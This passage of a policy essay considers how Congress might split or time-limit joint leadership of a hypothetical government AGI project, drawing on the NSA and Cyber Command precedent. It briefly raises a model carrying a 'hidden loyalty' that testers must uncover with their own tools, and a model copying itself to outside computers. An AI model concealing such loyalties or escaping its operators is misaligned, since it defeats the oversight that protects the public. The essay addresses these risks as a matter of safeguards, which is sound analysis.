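Suppose the project gives the operating arm a copy of its best model in June. The arm installs the copy in its own data centre and can carry out every mission by October. In December the project finishes a better model. Foreign governments are improving their defences too, so the arm soon needs the new model and has to ask the project for it.

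The secretary of defense could not then certify that the arm was capable of acquiring or developing its own models. To become capable, it would need its own researchers and enormous training runs, which would amount to a second AGI project. A government that had merged its AI companies to avoid having two projects would be unlikely to fund one. Because all six conditions must hold at once, failing this one would keep the same director in charge indefinitely.

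The problem is the phrase "capable of acquiring or developing", which Congress added in 2019. It makes sense for Cyber Command, which can hire its own programmers and contractors, but it could make a split impossible if it were copied into a law on AGI.

A better arrangement would let the arm rely on the project but give the arm a legal right to every new model as soon as the project's own intelligence staff began using it. The project could still supply a weaker version or one with a hidden loyalty, so independent testing would matter more than in the cyber case. The testers would need their own tools, because they could not rely on a model with a hidden loyalty to reveal it.

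Congress might also want conditions that guard against abuse of power, which the cyber rule lacks. Adding them to this list of conditions for a split would backfire. For example, if a split required proof that outside overseers could read every instruction given to the model, a director could keep both jobs by keeping the overseers out. Such conditions belong in a rule about when one person may keep both jobs.

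### Making the joint leadership expire

Congress could reverse the default. In another invented example, the law creating the project lets one director lead both sides for two years. After that, the operating arm gets its own Senate-confirmed head, or an acting head if the Senate hasn't confirmed anyone. Congress can extend the joint leadership only by passing a new law, and for no more than two additional years.

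A 2022 law, printed in the U.S. Code, offers a partial model. It moves responsibility for Cyber Command's main systems from the military services to the command. The transfer must happen when the command's new offices have enough staff and money and the commander thinks the time is right, or after five years, whichever comes first. A lack of readiness therefore can't delay the transfer beyond five years. The five years aren't up yet, so it is too early to know whether the department will meet the deadline.

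The end date for holding both jobs has to bind the person who holds them, since that person benefits from missing it. A 2023 law in the same part of the U.S. Code lets Cyber Command's commander run a three-year trial of hiring contractors for critical jobs, after which the commander may continue it, make it permanent or end it. That is reasonable for a small hiring programme, but an AGI director with the same freedom could keep both jobs past the end date.

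Under the cyber rule, one person keeps both jobs if officials do nothing, whereas an expiry date would split the jobs by default. With such a date, inaction by Mattis in 2018 or Hegseth in 2025 would have led to a split. To keep a single leader, supporters would need a majority in both chambers of Congress and, unless Congress overrode a veto, the president's signature.

The operating arm's dependence on the project would no longer automatically block a split. Congress could weigh it, as an argument for an extension, against the danger of leaving so much power with one person. The director would also have a reason to tell Congress more, because he would need its votes to extend his term. Congress could refuse unless independent testers had seen the models and overseers had read the instructions people gave the models.

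A five-year expiry on the joint post might not have changed much at Fort Meade. The post would first have expired in May 2015, when Cyber Command's teams were unfinished, and Congress would probably have extended it. The second expiry would have come in May 2020, when work on the command's launch platform was just beginning, and the third in 2025, a few weeks after Haugh's dismissal. Congress might have chosen a single leader each time, but it would have had to defend that choice.

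Extensions can become routine. Congress also gave section 702, the foreign surveillance programme, an expiry date, and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, though it changed the rules in the later two renewals. An expiry date might likewise give Congress regular chances to add safeguards to an AGI project, even if it never chose to have two leaders.

The date could also fall in the middle of a war, or Congress could let the joint leadership lapse because of an unrelated quarrel. The law could allow one emergency extension of perhaps 90 days, with immediate notice to Congress. The law would also need to guarantee the operating arm's supply of models, or its new head might take over an organisation that couldn't work.

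### One president, two leaders

Even if the law divided the job between two leaders, a president could still dismiss both on the same day, as Trump dismissed Haugh and Noble, and keep power concentrated by replacing them with two loyalists.

A second leader would add more protection to an automated AGI project than to Cyber Command. Carrying out an improper order at Cyber Command already requires the cooperation of many people, and a separate NSA director would be one more. If an AGI project needed only five people to carry out an attack, adding one person in a position to refuse would matter much more.

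Dividing command between two leaders could also slow the response to an attack or an accident. If the model started copying itself to computers outside the project, or a foreign government began wiping the project's data, two leaders who disagreed could lose hours. Chesney notes that supporters of the present arrangement value it because a joint head guarantees some process for settling conflicts. Two leaders would need to agree on such a process before an emergency.

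An AGI project with two leaders could make it easier to stop the system than to use it. Either leader might be able to disconnect the model at once, while using it to attack another country would require both to agree. This would work well if the model were out of control, but less well if it were needed to stop a foreign attack. The president could approve some defensive actions in advance, but responding to a surprise attack would still take longer with two leaders, and if the attack were fast enough, the delay could be disastrous.

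### Other joint posts have ended

The NSA and Cyber Command have kept a shared leader, but one case is weak evidence about whether other such arrangements would last. The Pentagon ended a similar one when it created Cyber Command, and the head of the Defense Information Systems Agency lost his second post as leader of a military unit. But the Pentagon did this by merging the unit into a larger command, which is easier than making it independent.

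The director of central intelligence is a closer parallel, because Congress divided that job in 2004 after more than half a century. So joint leadership can end after many years, even when the leader has the support of a powerful agency. But it took the attacks of September 11 to get Congress to make that change, and a government with an AGI project might not want to wait for a disaster.
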